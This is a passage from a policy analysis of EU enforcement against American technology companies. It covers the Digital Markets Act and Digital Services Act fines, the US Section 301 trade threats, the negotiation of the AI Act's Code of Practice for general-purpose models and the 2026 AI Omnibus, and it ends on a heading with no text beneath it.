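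Meta described the dispute as a "conflict of laws" between the EU and the US that no company could resolve. The Board held that this did not reduce Meta's responsibility, and legally that was right, because a company that cannot protect the data must stop sending it. But Meta's explanation is a fairly convincing account of why regulators were slow. No contract or internal policy could exempt Meta from Section 702, so regulators had little room for compromise. They could let the transfers continue or cut off a service with hundreds of millions of users while the Commission was negotiating a new agreement that would make the transfers lawful again. Regulators outside Ireland were also lenient with websites that used Google Analytics.

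The explanation has limits. Uber could not change American surveillance law either, but it could have adopted a valid transfer tool. Meta could have proposed ways to reduce what it sent, but Dixon noted that it did not do so during the inquiry. AI developers would find the argument even harder to use against the AI Act, because they control their own testing and security.

Companies can put off payment after a decision by going to court, which neither explanation covers. According to Business Recorder, the Irish regulator has imposed more than €4 billion in GDPR fines on large technology companies since 2020 but had collected only €17.5 million by early 2026, because companies had challenged all but two of its completed investigations. Meta has also continued to challenge drafts. The Law Society Gazette's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reports that in May the Irish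 High Court rejected the company's attempt to stop a preliminary draft proposing fines of up to €430 million. That case began in 2018, when a user complained that Facebook would not give him access to his own data.

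## EU fines on American platforms and the US trade response

National regulators issued the data transfer orders, but the Commission will enforce the AI Act's rules for AI models itself. The nearest precedent is its enforcement of two laws on large online platforms, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA). Between April 2025 and July 2026 the Commission used them to fine Apple, Meta, X and Google a total of €1.71 billion. President Trump threatened tariffs in response and demanded that the EU reverse the fines.

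### Two laws that the Commission enforces itself

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms many businesses need to reach their customers. It sets rules of conduct in advance, so the Commission does not have to prove harm to competition case by case, as it would in an ordinary antitrust investigation. The gatekeepers include Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. The first companies designated had to comply from 7 March 2024. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated violations.

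The DSA covers illegal content, advertising and the design of online services. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the maximum fine is 6% of turnover.

Under both the DMA and the DSA, the Commission opens formal proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, considers the reply and then decides. It can order the company to end the violation and impose daily penalties if the company does not comply. Under the DMA, the Commission must try to finish within 12 months of opening a case, but it faces no sanction for taking longer. The DSA sets no deadline. The Commission has a lot of freedom over when to act and how much to fine, and trade pressure could most easily influence those decisions.

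### The four decisions

| Company and law | Conduct | Fine | Opened | Decided | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, DMA | Restricting how app developers told customers about offers outside the App Store | €500 million | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
| Meta, DMA | Making users choose between personalised advertising and a paid subscription | €200 million | 25 March 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
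| X, DSA | Misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles for researchers | €120 million | 18 December 2023 | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
| Google, DMA | Favouring its own services in search and restricting how app developers directed customers elsewhere | €890 million | 25 March 2024 | 23 July 2026 | Almost 28 months |

Apple takes a commission on digital purchases in iPhone apps, so developers often want to sell subscriptions on their own websites. The DMA requires Apple to let them advertise those offers in the app and link to them free of charge. The Commission found that Apple's conditions prevented this and gave it 60 days to comply. In June 2025 Apple relaxed its rules on links but introduced new fees of up to 20% of a sale. On the day of the fine, the Commission also closed a separate case against Apple without a penalty because Apple had made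 it easier for iPhone users to choose a different web browser.

Meta's case was about consent. From November 2023, European users of Facebook and Instagram had to let Meta combine their data for personalised advertising or pay a monthly fee. The Commission found that Meta should also have offered a free version that used less of their data. Meta introduced a version with less personalised advertising in November 2024, so the fine covered only about eight months. The two sides kept arguing over whether the new version was good enough. In December 2025 the Commission, which had threatened daily penalties, accepted Meta's commitment to offer users a clearer choice from January 2026.

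X, the social network owned by Elon Musk, was the first company the Commission fined under the DSA. X's blue badge had once shown that Twitter had checked an account holder's identity. The Commission considered it deceptive because anyone could now buy one and X did little to check who the buyers were. The Commission also found that X's advertising archive left out basic information, such as who had paid for the ads, and that X put unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted public data. X had 60 working days to say how it would fix the badges and 90 to submit a plan for the rest. Its first visible response was to close the Commission's advertising account on the platform, and it then sued.

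Google's fine was the largest. The Commission found two violations, one in how Google ranked search results and one in its "anti-steering" rules (Campbell, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). Like Apple's, these rules limited how developers on its app store, Google Play, could direct customers to offers elsewhere. Google had loosened them and cut some of the fees in August 2025, almost a year before the decision. Google says that complying with the rules on search makes the product worse. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, complained that the DMA forces it to remove features such as instant hotel prices (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, replied that products should succeed because they are better, not because they belong to the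 company running the search engine.

In three of the four cases, the company had changed something in its product by the time of the decision or within months of it. The changes were partial, and Apple's new fees offset some of the developers' gains. But the record is better than in the transfer disputes, where Meta paid nothing for years and never had to suspend its transfers. Compliance was also easier for these companies because they could alter a fee or a menu without any change in American law.

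### American pressure in 2025

Trump's second administration objected to the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) from the start. In February 2025 he signed a memorandum on foreign taxes, fines and regulations that affect American companies. According to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025), the White House made clear it would scrutinise both laws. It had in mind Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices that the United States judges unfair to its commerce. Trump's first administration had opened Section 301 investigations into European taxes on digital services, but the governments reached a deal before any tariffs took effect.

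In July 2025 Trump and Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a trade deal at Turnberry, his golf resort in Scotland. The US would cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The two sides published the terms in a joint statement on 21 August, which had three commitments on digital trade:

- Both sides would address "unjustified digital trade barriers".
- The EU would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms operators wanted to charge services that send a lot of traffic, such as Netflix.
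- Neither side would put customs duties on electronic transmissions.

The joint statement did not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, although PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the Trump administration had pressed for changes to the DSA during the talks. Paula Pinho, the Commission's chief spokesperson, said afterwards that digital rules were not part of the deal and called them and the trade agreement "two completely different issues", according to GMT8 Press' *The EU reiterates its right to set digital rules* (2025).

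Pinho was right that the EU had not agreed to change any law. But the two sides did not define "unjustified", so Washington could accuse the EU of breaking the deal every time it fined an American company. The statement was also a political document and not legally binding, unlike the adequacy decisions that followed the data agreements. If the Commission had quietly promised leniency during the trade talks, nobody could have challenged that promise with an annulment action.

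Pinho was responding to Trump, who had threatened countries four days after the joint statement with tariffs and restrictions on exports of American chips if they had digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory, and it denied that its rules singled out American firms (PYMNTS).

On 5 September 2025 the Commission announced a €2.95 billion fine on Google for favouring its own services in online advertising technology. This was an ordinary antitrust case rather than a DMA case, but the distinction mattered little to the US government. Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation the same day (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, pressed EU ministers to reconsider their digital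 rules and linked this to lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium.

The December fine on X was the smallest of the four but led to the sharpest reaction of the year. On 16 December the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which runs Section 301 cases, threatened to retaliate against European service companies. Bloomberg's *US Threatens to Strike Back Against EU Firms for Digital Tax* lists Siemens and Spotify among the possible targets. USTR also named Mistral AI, a French AI developer, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Section 301 allows fees and restrictions on foreign services as well as tariffs on goods, so the US could use it against Mistral, Europe's best-known AI company.

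A week later, on 23 December, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States and accused them of pressing American platforms to censor opinions. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had helped design the DSA. The others worked for private organisations: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. The Commission condemned the bans and asked for an explanation.

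The visa bans had no legal effect on any EU decision. Unlike tariffs, which fall on European exporters, they affected individuals who write the rules or supply evidence about whether platforms follow them. Four of the five people banned had no power to fine anyone. It is hard to measure whether the bans made officials or researchers more cautious, though they had an obvious reason to be.

### The Section 301 announcement of July 2026

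In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump could not use emergency powers to impose his broadest tariffs. The administration turned to Section 301 to rebuild them, and USTR was now opening and finishing Section 301 cases quickly. This made the threat against EU digital rules more credible.

The US also tried talks for a while. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in April that Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". ITIF, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, quoted the remark in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). Greer told a congressional committee the same month that he hoped to see "outcomes" from the EU, South Korea and Australia on digital regulation, according to The Korea Times (2026). In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff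 on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). That dispute is separate because national governments, not the Commission, impose those taxes.

The dispute over fines came to a head within a few days in July:

- **16 July:** Google lost its final appeal against an EU antitrust fine of about $4.5 billion over its Android operating system.
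- **21 July:** Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, reported that 25 members of Congress had asked Trump for trade investigations. Their complaint was about the DMA and the DSA, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, explains.
- **23 July:** The Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA.
- **24 July:** Trump announced on social media an immediate trade investigation into what he called the "robbing" of American companies. He said that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff on the EU.

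Greer had responded on the day of the fine. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he called it part of an "increasingly aggressive approach" and said the EU was putting the Turnberry deal in doubt. He also attacked two other recent DMA actions, on Android and on Google Search, as "de facto forced technology transfer". The Commission had opened both proceedings in January, the first on giving rival AI assistants the same access to Android that Google's Gemini has, and the second on sharing search data with competitors, possibly including AI chatbots. American AI products were already part of the dispute, though under competition law and not the AI Act.

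### Whether USTR opened the case

By late November 2026, four months after Trump's post, USTR had apparently not opened the investigation. A Section 301 case starts only when USTR formally initiates it, and USTR has to notify interested parties, let them comment, and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) lists the cases in force and pending in August. None is about EU digital rules, and the firm mentions the fines only as something USTR "may" investigate.

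By 19 November, USTR had still not announced such an investigation in its press releases, where it had announced every other new investigation that year. Greer published a statement on relations with the EU in October, but it was about a European loan to Airbus.

USTR has not opened the investigation, so there is no official scope that could include the AI Act. The complaints that led to Trump's announcement were about the DMA, the DSA and the fines. USTR could still include the AI Act later, because it can define a case as broadly as it likes. Its investigation of Brazil covered digital trade, electronic payments, ethanol, corruption and illegal deforestation.

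The Brazilian case also shows that these threats can turn into tariffs. USTR opened the case in July 2025 on Trump's instructions and a year later imposed a 25% tariff on Brazilian goods, with many exemptions. It moved faster on the 60 cases it opened in March 2026 over goods made with forced labour, reaching its findings 82 days later and putting tariffs in force by 24 July. At that speed, a case against EU digital rules opened in December 2026 could produce tariffs by spring 2027.

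USTR could meet the legal test without much difficulty. It has to find that a foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens American commerce, but it does not have to show that the EU broke any international agreement. The United States argues that the DMA's size thresholds catch mostly American companies. The Commission replies that the thresholds apply to everyone and that ByteDance is a gatekeeper too. Both claims are true. American companies dominate these markets, so almost any rule based on size would fall mainly on them. USTR could call that discrimination, even if a neutral tribunal might not.

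Section 301 cannot reverse a fine. Only the Commission can withdraw its decision, and only the EU courts can annul it. Tariffs could make the decision more expensive for Europe, but the United States would still depend on the Commission to give way.

### The tariffs of November 2026 are a separate matter

On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed new tariffs on the EU under the same law but for a different reason. It found that 14 economies had policies that led to excess manufacturing capacity and burdened American commerce (USTR (2026)). The 14 include the EU, China, Japan and India, according to Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026). The proposed rate for European goods is 15%, and USTR will take comments until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

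These tariffs are based on overcapacity investigations, not digital rules. USTR opened the investigations in March, before the Google fine, and officials described them as a way to rebuild the tariffs that the Supreme Court had struck down. *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (Gaveas, 2026) reports that the Commission rejected the accusation of overcapacity and told Washington to respect the agreed 15% ceiling. The European Parliament had also obtained safeguards in case the US broke its side of the deal.

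The two disputes could still affect each other. If the Commission is trying to hold the US to a 15% tariff ceiling, it has a reason to avoid announcing another large fine in the same week.

### Did trade pressure soften enforcement?

There is some evidence that trade policy has delayed enforcement. In early September 2025, press reports said that the Commission had postponed its advertising technology fine on Google because Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected. The US had promised to lower its tariffs on European cars but had not yet done so. This is the clearest known case, but the delay lasted only a few days and the fine was still close to €3 billion.

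The Commission opened DMA cases against Google, Apple and Meta on the same day, but it decided Google's 15 months after the other two and 16 months past the DMA's target. Trade pressure may explain the delay, but Google also kept proposing new designs for its search results, which hotels, airlines and comparison sites disagreed about, so the Commission had more to assess. The Commission also had at least as much reason to hold back in April 2025, when it decided the Apple and Meta cases three weeks after Trump had announced tariffs on almost the entire world. The delay is therefore weak evidence for the claim that enforcement has softened.

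The small size of the fines is more suspicious. Apple and Meta were each fined roughly 0.15% of annual turnover, when the legal maximum was 10%. Google's fine was about 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $403 billion. X's €120 million fine was heavier relative to its revenue, which is perhaps a few billion dollars. Before the April 2025 decisions, press reports said officials planned modest fines to avoid provoking Trump.

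The Commission attributed the amounts to the gravity and duration of the violations. Duration partly explains them, since gatekeepers had been required to comply with the DMA for just over a year and Meta's violation lasted eight months. But in March 2024, when Joe Biden was president, the Commission had fined Apple over €1.8 billion for similar restrictions on music streaming apps alone. That violation had lasted almost ten years, yet nearly all of the fine was a lump sum that the Commission added because its usual formula gave an amount too small to deter a company like Apple. It could have applied the same reasoning in 2025 to restrictions that affected all apps, but it fined Apple less than a third as much. Trade pressure may not have been the reason, since a regulator applying a new law for the first time also has cause to be careful when a court will examine its reasoning.

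It is harder to tell whether American pressure influenced settlements. In September 2025 the Commission closed an antitrust case against Microsoft over the Teams messaging app without a fine, after Microsoft agreed to sell its Office software without Teams at a lower price. In December it accepted Meta's changes without imposing daily penalties. Regulators settled cases like these long before Trump. On the day it fined X, the Commission also accepted commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency, one of the issues in X's case. It would probably not have fined an American company while settling with a Chinese-owned one if it had been trying to please Washington.

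The best evidence against the claim is that the Commission kept acting after each threat. It fined X three months after Trump had threatened a Section 301 case. In January 2026, a month after the visa bans, it opened a new DSA investigation of X over sexualised images made with the company's Grok chatbot. It fined Google two days after news of the lawmakers' letter. Some American critics agree that the pressure failed. ITIF complains in *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) that the EU's general approach to American companies "has not changed". ITIF was arguing for tougher measures, so it had a reason to call the milder ones useless, but the dates of the Commission's actions support its view.

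The Commission denies that it trades enforcement for tariff relief. It has repeatedly said that its digital rules are not negotiable, and after the Google fine its spokesperson Thomas Regnier again defended them as a matter of fair competition. The denial is credible regarding the laws themselves, because the EU did not amend the DMA or the DSA as part of the Turnberry deal, but less convincing regarding the timing of enforcement, given the reports about Šefčovič.

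The Commission did not withdraw the Google fine, but it tried in other ways to avoid escalating the wider trade dispute. In early August 2026, about two weeks after Trump had promised that the EU would "pay a very big price", it extended the suspension of its own retaliatory measures against the US, according to EY's *Trade Talking Points* (2026).

EU legislators have conceded more in other areas. They narrowed their laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains after businesses complained, and the US said that this did not go far enough, as Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) reports. European companies also wanted those changes, so American pressure does not fully explain them. It is easier for the EU to amend a law that its own industry dislikes than to drop an announced fine, because dropping the fine would look like surrender and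 upset the competitors that had complained.

In the cases that became public, trade pressure therefore probably affected when the Commission acted and perhaps how much it fined, but it did not stop the Commission from acting. Outsiders would have little evidence if officials decided not to open an investigation, or delayed one for a year before formally starting it.

That gap matters more for AI models than for platforms. App developers and rival search services lose money when Apple or Google breaks the rules, so they complain and can sue in national courts. A lab that tests a model too lightly may not harm competitors in a way they can see, and no national regulator can take over if the AI Office decides to wait.

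## How the AI Act's model rules were negotiated before they could be enforced

Unlike the platform laws, the AI Act's rules for models were still open to negotiation in 2025. The legislators had left the details of Article 55's safety duties to a later Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it between 2024 and July 2025, with input from the companies that would have to follow it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act itself. Both negotiations ended before the Commission could fine any model developer, and neither involved a court.

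### Who drafted the Code

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups. A public consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission (2024). Nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024, including model developers, companies that build on their models, academics and civil society groups. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took written comments on each.

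Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, under a rule that nobody could reveal who had said what. Other participants received only high-level minutes. The separate workshops were practical because the labs knew most about how they tested their models, and a voluntary code that no lab signed would have been useless. But the workshops also gave the labs more influence than other participants had, because only the labs could make the Code fail by refusing to sign.

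Nine of the experts wrote the Safety and Security chapter. Its three chairs were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian machine learning pioneer, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Code was due on 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*), but the Commission did not publish it until 10 July. The duties it explains began to apply on 2 August, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

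### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

A developer that signs the chapter must adopt a safety and security framework, a document describing how it manages the risks of its models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires the framework to define tiers of risk, explain which risks the developer considers acceptable and describe the protections needed at each tier. The framework must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. The developer must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and must review the framework at least once a year.

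Before releasing a model, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment. Suppose that a lab is worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would describe how that might happen, test the model, estimate the risk and compare the result with its own criteria. If the risk was too high, it would add safeguards and assess the model again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention, and signatories must always assess them:

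- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

For each model, the developer sends the AI Office a report of the results, in which it must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The developer may also have to publish a summary.

Qualified outside evaluators must assess the model too. They need adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer can skip outside evaluation only if it has shown that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find evaluators and failed.

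The exception for similarly safe models could cover many releases. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing three models of different sizes together. If the company could show that the largest, Opus, was safe and gave the smaller Sonnet similar protections, it would have less to do for Sonnet. This avoids repeating expensive tests on weaker models, but works only if the first assessment was good.

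Signatories must also track serious incidents and report them to regulators, within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Reporting an incident does not count as an admission of wrongdoing.

The chapter is much more specific than Article 55 about process, but each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. The Code requires frameworks to be state of the art, and the AI Office can object that one falls short, but it has no common threshold to apply. In November 2026, several civil society groups complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

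The Commission could also reduce the number of companies covered without changing any of the safety duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models, and asked the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the rules to the most advanced ones.

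### What changed between the drafts

Earlier drafts included key performance indicators that the AI Office could have used to check each commitment. The drafters removed them in March 2025, which made compliance harder to measure. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the drafters sharpened the reporting commitments instead and that nobody should expect the indicators to return. That draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The lower number alone is little evidence that the code became weaker, because the drafters merged some commitments.

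The drafters of the code of practice weakened its treatment of fundamental rights, then partly restored it. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the third draft of the code left discrimination and privacy out of the main list of risks. The digital rights group CDT objected to this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), and another campaign group, CAIDP, complained that assessing these risks had become "optional". The final text still leaves rights off the main list, but signatories must again consider them when they compile a list of possible systemic risks. Each company decides whether a particular rights risk is systemic, whereas it must always assess the four risks listed above.

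The drafters kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with the two exceptions, despite strong opposition. Some companies argued that the AI Act allows internal testing instead and that the Code should make outside testing voluntary. Industry groups called the requirement "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

The copyright rules became stricter in some respects and looser in others. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, pointed out that the third draft, in March, only encouraged developers to publish a summary of their copyright policy, which they had previously been expected to do. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code* compares the third draft with the final version, from July. The third draft required developers only to make their "best efforts" to obey certain machine-readable signals that rights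 holders use to keep their work out of training data, and the final version made this a firm commitment. But the final version also narrowed the duty to avoid piracy websites to sites that a court or public authority has recognised as persistent infringers.

The labs won important concessions, but the negotiations also produced a final version with more detailed safety duties than the Act itself contains.

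### Which American labs signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the full Code. They were among the 26 initial signatories that the Commission announced on 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Google signed but warned about unintended consequences of the AI Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the AI Act, and would hold back European companies that wanted to build on the most advanced models. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the opposite position, that the Code helps companies meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

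Kaplan had a reasonable point about outside evaluation. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, mention internal or independent external testing, so a developer could argue that the law lets it test its own models. The point is less convincing as a reason to reject the whole Code, because Article 55 already requires Meta to carry out testing, reduce risks and report incidents whether or not it signs.

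xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it supported the promotion of AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions over-reach. xAI and several other labs had already published safety frameworks of their own, which probably made this chapter easier to accept. Copyright commitments carried a different risk, because rights holders were suing AI companies over their training data.

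### What refusing to sign costs

A company may legally refuse to sign. It must then show in some other way that it meets each duty, and it loses the legal certainty that signatories get, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains. This applies to xAI on transparency and copyright, and to Meta on every duty.

A company that does not sign the Code has to design its own method of compliance and persuade the AI Office that it is good enough. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned that such companies might face closer scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. The Act supports that expectation, since it requires the Commission to take account of commitments under a code when it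 sets a fine.

The Commission also promised to treat signatories that initially fell short as acting in good faith and to help them instead of punishing them, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The law firm thought this could create a two-tier system. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. A company outside the taskforce has less say in how the rules develop.

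But under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the Act. By not signing, Meta therefore gave up some goodwill and convenience, but not a guaranteed defence. How much it lost depends on how the AI Office treats signatories now that it can enforce the rules.

### What the US government objected to

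The Trump administration opposed European AI regulation before the Code was finished. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft Code and had lobbied several European governments. Bertuzzi reported that the administration criticised the Code again when the Commission approved it in August.

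The April letter is hard to connect with particular changes in the text. The drafters had already dropped the performance indicators and loosened the treatment of fundamental rights in March, before the letter became public, and some provisions became firmer afterwards. Vance's speech came before the March draft and might have encouraged caution, but the developers were asking for many of the same changes in their comments. Their lobbying is the simpler explanation, because they made specific requests and had a direct channel to the drafters.

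Washington wanted most of all to stop the Code, but the Commission approved it on 1 August, five days after the Turnberry trade deal.

### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed amending the Act itself on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), usually called the AI Omnibus. An omnibus is a law that makes many amendments at once. The proposal's most important part concerned high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, lending, education and policing, or as safety components in products such as medical devices. Most of the rules for these systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

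The Commission wanted the countdown to these rules to begin only once it had confirmed that technical standards and other support were available, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, turned those deadlines into fixed dates. This gave companies certainty and the full delay, regardless of when the standards are ready.

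| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | **2 December 2027** |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | **2 August 2028** |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
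| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Parliament and the Council rejected some of the Commission's other ideas. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives two examples. The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems in a public database if the companies themselves had judged them not to be high-risk. The legislators kept the requirement but simplified it. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity data, to detect bias. The legislators themselves added the ban on sexual images, so the Omnibus added regulation as well as removing it.

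The legislators did loosen other rules. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. AI in machinery will mostly fall under the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements.

Talks broke down in April 2026 over the product laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the two sides reached a deal in early May. Parliament approved it in June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

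### What it changed for general-purpose models

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not amend the articles that determine which models carry systemic risk, what their developers must do, how the Commission investigates them or how much it can fine them. It also keeps the transition period for older models, so a developer that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 still has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

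The legislators made one direct change, to the legal status of codes. They removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure that would have given the code general validity throughout the EU. The Commission now only has to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result. The legislators explained that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance. Companies can still rely on a code the Commission considers adequate, but the Commission has lost one way of making the Code of Practice more authoritative. A formal approval would also have been a more obvious target for a lawsuit than a published assessment.

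The other changes concern products built on models and mostly strengthen the AI Office. If one company or corporate group makes the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office alone now supervises the product under the Act. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, courts and products under separate safety laws. The AI Office can inspect premises, impose fines and make a company's promises legally binding. It must receive adequate resources, though the legislators did not specify an amount.

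Some of the general rules also affect AI labs. A lab with an image generator must have reasonable safeguards against sexual images made without consent. A lab that already had a system on the market got four more months to mark its output. These rules don't reduce the testing, reporting or security duties in Article 55.

The Omnibus is evidence against the transfer cycle because no court forced this compromise, though only weak evidence, since it was mainly about high-risk systems. The Code more closely resembles the cycle's first step because the Commission accepted a text the labs had helped shape. Unlike the data agreements, the Code is voluntary and leaves the underlying law in force.

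### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The official explanation for the delay is that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason. European standards bodies write these standards, which turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate, into specific procedures and tests. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, and many governments were late as well. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which national contact point would handle market surveillance.

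This explanation fits what was delayed. The high-risk rules depended on standards and national authorities that were not ready, whereas the model rules had a finished Code and a single enforcer. But while missing standards gave the EU a reason to postpone deadlines, they do not explain why the package also relaxed staff training duties and moved machinery to another law.

European companies had asked for relief on a larger scale. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly ruled out any pause, but four months later it proposed a delay of at most 16 months for high-risk systems and none for models. The late standards may have been decisive, since they let the Commission justify a delay without appearing to give in to lobbying. The breakdown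 in April also suggests that European industry had influence, because the dispute was about how the Act should apply to manufactured products.

The EU's worry about competitiveness made the Commission more receptive. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that complicated regulation was holding back European technology companies. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus came with proposals to simplify data and cybersecurity rules. It was therefore part of a broader programme rather than a response to one law's problems. The legislators also extended reliefs for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, which helps growing European firms much more than Google or OpenAI.

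American pressure probably contributed to the package, but it explains the details less well than the other causes do. The *Financial Times* reported shortly before the proposal that EU officials were discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. American companies also sell high-risk systems, so they benefit from the delay. However, a package designed mainly to satisfy Washington would presumably have eased the rules for general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American. The EU did not change those duties or their start date, and it gave the AI Office more power over the same companies' products.

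## The first months of AI Act enforcement against American labs

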